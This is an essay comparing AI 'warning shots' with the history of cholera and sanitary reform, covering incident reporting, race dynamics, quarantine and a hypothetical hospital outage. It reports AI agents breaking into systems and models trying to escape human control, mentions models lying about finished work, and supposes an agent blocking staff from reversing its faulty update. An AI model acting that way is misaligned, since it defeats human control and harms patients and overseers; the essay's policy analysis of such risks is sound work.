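| Who pays and who gains | Mostly the same town | Developers and countries fear losing to rivals | Lowers it | A theoretical model and some political evidence |
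| Stability of the threat | The same type of bacterium throughout | Systems change within months | Lowers it for detailed rules | Analogy |

### Novelty and repetition

Cholera was new too, so AI's newness is no reason to expect a weaker response. It is more worrying that French newspapers paid far less attention to the second cholera epidemic, when the disease was familiar, than to the first. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts the same for AI, saying "it won't be news" when models try a little harder to escape human control than they did last time.

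Because cholera kept returning, Britain also had chances to correct its mistakes. Parliament tightened the rules on London's water after the second epidemic, and the fourth exposed a company that was breaking them. AI incidents recur within months, but most have been small enough to dismiss one at a time.

Regulators could deal with this by grouping related incidents. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points to European rules for financial firms, which let several computer failures count as one if they share a root cause. Under a similar rule, the break-ins by AI agents in the spring and summer of 2026 might have counted as one large incident. But officials would first have to agree on what to count, and the paper notes that definitions of an "AI incident" still vary a lot.

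### Deaths that anyone could count

In 1866, the East London water company denied fault for months, but it could not hide the deaths. *The Final Catastrophe* (Luckin, 1977) reports that cholera killed 116 people per 10,000 in Stepney, compared with 18 in London as a whole and two in Hanover Square.

On 2 August the company's engineer, Charles Greaves, assured readers of *The Times* that the company had not supplied "a drop of unfiltered water" for several years. Farr had already found uncovered reservoirs on maps of the company's works, although an 1852 law banned them so close to the city. The chemical test he asked for found nothing wrong with the water. On 7 August the government told the Commons that the water was safe when it left the filter beds, and that the Privy Council had no power to enforce its suggestions to the company (Hansard). By Christmas, Greaves had admitted that staff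 had tacit permission to use unfiltered water when demand was very high.

In 1893, Hart recalled in *Cholera* that an entry about a pump repair in the company's books had revealed the fault. He got so many dates and figures wrong that his account is weak evidence, but the company probably had some of the proof even then. Farr could apply pressure without that proof because his death counts were public.

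With AI, the developer usually owns the records of what a system did. The harm may also be spread too thinly to notice. Around 700,000 people die by suicide worldwide each year. If a popular chatbot contributed to 1,000 more deaths, the total would rise by about 0.14%, and no district would stand out. Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute told a conference in June 2026 that harm to children from chatbots was harder to study than harm from social media, because the conversations are often one-to-one (Bracy (2026), in *AI risks are here*). Even with social media, getting enough evidence for action took whistleblowers and companies' internal studies.

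Harm from AI can be harder to see than cholera was. This is one of the better-supported differences, since OpenAI did not disclose two earlier break-ins by its agents until outsiders had found them. An AI agent that shuts down a city's power would be much more visible, so the problem is worst for slow or private harms.

### A remedy with other uses

Clean water also reduced typhoid and dysentery, so towns had reason to maintain their waterworks between cholera epidemics. Some supporters of the waterworks did not need to care about disease. Davenport and colleagues think northern textile towns got cheap, clean piped water partly because the mills needed soft water.

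Some AI safety measures have similar everyday uses. Fixing security flaws protects a bank from human criminals as well as from AI agents, and a company that checks whether its model lies about what work it has finished also has a better product to sell. A limit on how powerful a model a company may train has no such everyday use. It costs the company money every year, and if it works, nobody sees the disaster it prevented.

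Measures against the most extreme AI dangers therefore probably have the least everyday support. This inference comes from the history of waterworks, and no AI rule is old enough to test it.

### Sewers and rules

Bazalgette's sewers did not depend on public interest. In an 1891 passage quoted by Halliday (2019), *The Times* wrote that Londoners knew "as a rule, nothing" of the great sewer beneath them. It also credited the sewer with adding twenty years to their chance of life, far more than the studies of English towns would support. By 1891 inner London had 5.5 million people, more than twice as many as when Bazalgette designed the system, which could carry 2 billion litres a day (Museum of London's *How Bazalgette built London's first super sewer*).

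Even sewers need money and supervision in the long run. London has just added a £5 billion tunnel to deal with sewage overflows into the Thames (Giovacchini, 2025). In September 2026, MPs expected Thames Water, which serves 16 million customers, to run out of money by the end of the year (EFRA Committee, *Reject Thames Water investors*, 2026).

But a sewer is much easier to keep than to abandon. If the operator fails, the government has to replace it, because millions of people would notice within days that the sewers had stopped working. Few people notice when a regulator loses staff or a company relaxes a test. That makes rules easier to undo, as happened with some American banking rules and President Biden's order on AI safety tests.

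Safeguards built into computer chips might outlast a rule, but data centres replace their chips every few years, and somebody would have to choose to include the safeguards again each time.

### Competition between developers and countries

A town that built a sewer paid for it and got most of the benefit, though the sewage harmed people downstream. That benefit depended little on whether other towns built sewers too. AI developers and governments, by contrast, often say they cannot slow down because a rival would overtake them.

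*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this as a race in which the winner takes nearly everything, and a disaster hurts both sides whoever causes it. It finds that a warning shot by itself would not change the race much, and could even speed it up. A simplified version shows why. Let V be the value of winning, D the cost of a disaster, p the chance that a developer's own system is safe, and q the chance that its rival's is. The payoffs are

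winning = p × V − (1 − p) × D

losing = −(1 − q) × D.

The advantage of winning over losing is therefore p × V + (p − q) × D. If V is 100 and both systems have a 90 per cent chance of being safe, the advantage is 90 however bad the disaster would be. But suppose a developer thinks its own system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 80 per cent. If a warning shot raises its estimate of D from 100 to 1,000, the advantage grows from 100 to 190, and the developer has more reason to race because it is more afraid of what its rival might build.

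With the same numbers, however, a warning could help the two sides reach an agreement. If both systems have a 90 per cent chance of being safe and each developer has an even chance of winning, racing is worth 45 − 0.1 × D to each, compared with zero if both stop. That is 35 when D is 100, but −55 when D is 1,000. At the higher value, both would prefer to stop, provided that each could check that the other had stopped. The paper accepts that a warning could work if it led to legal liability or other measures that changed the payoffs. OpenAI also paused part of its training after the July break-in without waiting for its rivals, which the model would not predict, though a partial pause is weak evidence.

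Quarantine is a closer comparison for AI than sewers are. Towns could lay sewers without waiting for an international agreement, but a port with strict quarantine could lose trade to its competitors, so merchants fought it. France organised the first international conference on common quarantine rules in 1851, but governments did not agree on a lasting convention until 1892, and a permanent international health office opened only in 1907.

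If AI followed this pattern, rules that mainly benefit the country adopting them could come quickly, while agreements between rivals might take decades. The Chernobyl treaties took only five months, but they required much less of governments than a limit on AI development would.

### A threat that stayed the same

The cholera bacterium hardly changed during the period of sanitary reform. The "classical" type seems to have caused all six pandemics between 1817 and 1923, according to *Vibrio cholerae, classification, pathogenesis, immune response, and trends in vaccine development*. A genome reconstructed from the preserved intestine of someone who died in 1849 also resembles those of other known classical strains (*The past, present and future of ancient bacterial DNA*). The kind of sand filter that London companies used in the 1850s could therefore still protect Hamburg's neighbours in 1892.

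AI systems change so fast that a detailed test could be out of date before a regulator finishes writing it. Broader duties should last longer. For example, a duty to report break-ins by AI agents would still make sense after the model that prompted it was retired.

The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book contrasts AI failures with the 1967 fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers could trace the fire's probable cause to particular wires and a leaking coolant line, but AI developers cannot find the equivalent fault inside a model, so they retrain it until the bad behaviour becomes rare. That seems right about the models, but OpenAI could still identify and fix weaknesses in its test environment. British officials also made water safer before anyone had shown how the cholera bacterium worked. Partial understanding can be enough if the remedy happens to block the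 route by which the harm spreads, but a more capable AI system, unlike cholera, might find another route.

### Arguments about relying on warning shots

The main argument for expecting a warning shot to help is that ministers find it hard to justify large costs to prevent something that has never happened, and a limited harm gives them an example that voters have already seen. The best evidence that this can work is the study of German waterworks after the 1866 cholera epidemic, although it suggests that most of the waterworks would have opened without the epidemic.

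*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an essay on an online forum, argues that warning shots change institutions, and uses the Soviet satellite Sputnik as its example. Sputnik killed nobody, and within a year of its launch in 1957 the United States had opened NASA, which still exists. But NASA's purpose was to catch up with a rival, so a similar shock in AI could create a lasting institution that speeds up the race.

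A comment on another forum essay, *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, objects that the idea of a warning shot is circular. A sceptic can call an event a minor bug if nothing terrible happened, and an event that was terrible is a disaster, not a warning. People can avoid this by stating beforehand which events would change their minds. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) similarly proposes that developers decide in advance what counts as an incident.

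According to the essay, people learn from events only if they are prepared to interpret them. The epidemic of 1866 supports this. Farr wrote that it "quite reminds me of the Southwark slaughter" of 1854, and he suspected the water within weeks. Most of London's medical officers of health saw the same deaths but preferred to blame overcrowding, poor drainage or even clay soil.

But Luckin also concludes that the public demanded stricter control of the water companies because one of them had admitted to breaking the law, not because people had changed their minds about how cholera spread. Over the next thirty years, officials monitored London's water increasingly well. The law of 1852 had made it possible to hold a company at fault without first settling the scientific dispute. One case cannot prove much, but a clear rule set before an accident may do more good than persuading everyone of a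 theory about AI.

Some people worry that a harm caused by a weak system would lead to the wrong remedy. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might then argue that they had to build more powerful systems to defend against the next attack. The supplement's historical examples are also discouraging. COVID-19 did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though many experts thought a laboratory leak was possible. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), but only if those politicians had prepared beforehand.

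London's first sewers were a wrong remedy for cholera because they polluted the city's drinking water. Londoners survived that mistake and were able to notice it in later epidemics. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that after an AI emergency, governments need robust solutions and not "shallow, local patches". Patches may be all that a first response can achieve, which would be acceptable if there were time for a second response.

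There may be no warning. The supplement argues that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any warning would have to come from a much weaker system. Others reply that AI abilities are very uneven, so a system could be good enough to attempt something dangerous and still fail. The models that broke into Hugging Face fit that description, although their failure does not show how a far more capable system would behave.

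Even if a survivable AI disaster came before an unsurvivable one, governments would still need to respond quickly. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious but survivable disaster is 20 per cent, and that of an unsurvivable one is 2 per cent. The survivable disaster would then come first about 91 per cent of the time. But if governments took 16 years to act, as Britain did between its first cholera epidemic and the Public Health Act of 1848, the chance of an unsurvivable disaster in the meantime would be 28 per cent. These yearly chances are invented, and the real risk would probably rise as systems improved. Cholera offers no evidence about this danger, because even its worst epidemics killed only a small share of the population.

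Some campaigners are more hopeful because an AI disaster that could kill everyone would also kill politicians, who might act before it happened if they understood the risk. Governments did grasp the importance of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one, but their first response was to build them. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament but could not agree on how to achieve it.

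In September 2026, fear of future harm did move some American politicians. Members of Congress called for new rules after an Anthropic researcher warned publicly that AI could escape human control (Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026)). Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan group in the House under the slogan "We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike" (Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (2026)). A week later, lawmakers proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026)).

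This is only a partial test, since the Hugging Face break-in had happened two months earlier. The president largely dismissed the warnings (WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026)), and Washington was slow to act even when the heads of AI companies asked for regulation (ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026)). Awareness can lead to bills without a disaster. Chadwick's campaign also made progress for years without an epidemic, but he could point to people who were already dying of fever.

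### If AI shut down hospitals for five days

A hypothetical case can help show which parts of a response might last. Suppose a software company uses AI agents to maintain the computers of 60 English hospitals. One night an agent installs a faulty update. When staff try to reverse it, the agent blocks them so that it can complete its task. Doctors lose access to records, test results and drug orders for five days before engineers regain control.

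At first, people might not realise that AI was responsible. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* imagines a similar disaster in intensive care units, in which early reports blame power cuts and bad software updates, and much of the public has lost interest by the time investigators find the cause. The deaths would also be hard to count. If 1,000 patients would normally die in those hospitals over five days and 1,080 died instead, statisticians could probably detect the increase, since chance would usually change the total by only about 30. But they could rarely say which patients would otherwise have lived.

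A large outage does not guarantee reform. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and disrupted hospitals in several countries. Congress held a hearing but passed no law in response.

If the British government did respond, it might set up an office to investigate. The proposed incident regime would require developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours and would give the agency extensive access to the AI system. A temporary task force could do this work, but it would probably close once the hospitals were running normally, like the boards of health of 1831–32. An existing body with other work to do would be safer. Farr's office kept counting deaths between epidemics because Parliament had created it to register births, marriages and deaths.

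The government could also require hospitals to show that they can work for three days without AI, and require suppliers to report whenever doctors lose access to records for more than an hour. New models would not make these duties obsolete, because they concern what happens to patients and not how the software works. Enforcement would be easier if a hospital had to pass a drill before installing an AI system. A similar requirement has probably helped American drug law to last, but we can only infer by analogy that a hospital drill would last too. If the drill were voluntary, busy hospitals would probably skip it.

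The works would include copies of patient records on separate machines that no agent could alter, and drug pumps that nurses could control by hand. These would also help during floods, power cuts and attacks by human hackers, so hospitals would have reasons to maintain them long after the outage. The main threat to them would be cost-cutting, because a backup that sits idle for years is an obvious saving. Strait warned the June conference that what AI removes in the name of efficiency is sometimes "the very thing you needed". The equipment would also wear out far sooner than a brick sewer.

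The drills and backups would probably outlast a special task force. Britain could introduce them on its own, and they would save lives in ordinary emergencies. But they would protect patients only from the next outage. They would not reveal why the agent had blocked the staff, or stop its developer from training a more capable one. A hospital regulator would have no authority to look into that, so the investigators would need access to the developer as well as the hospitals.
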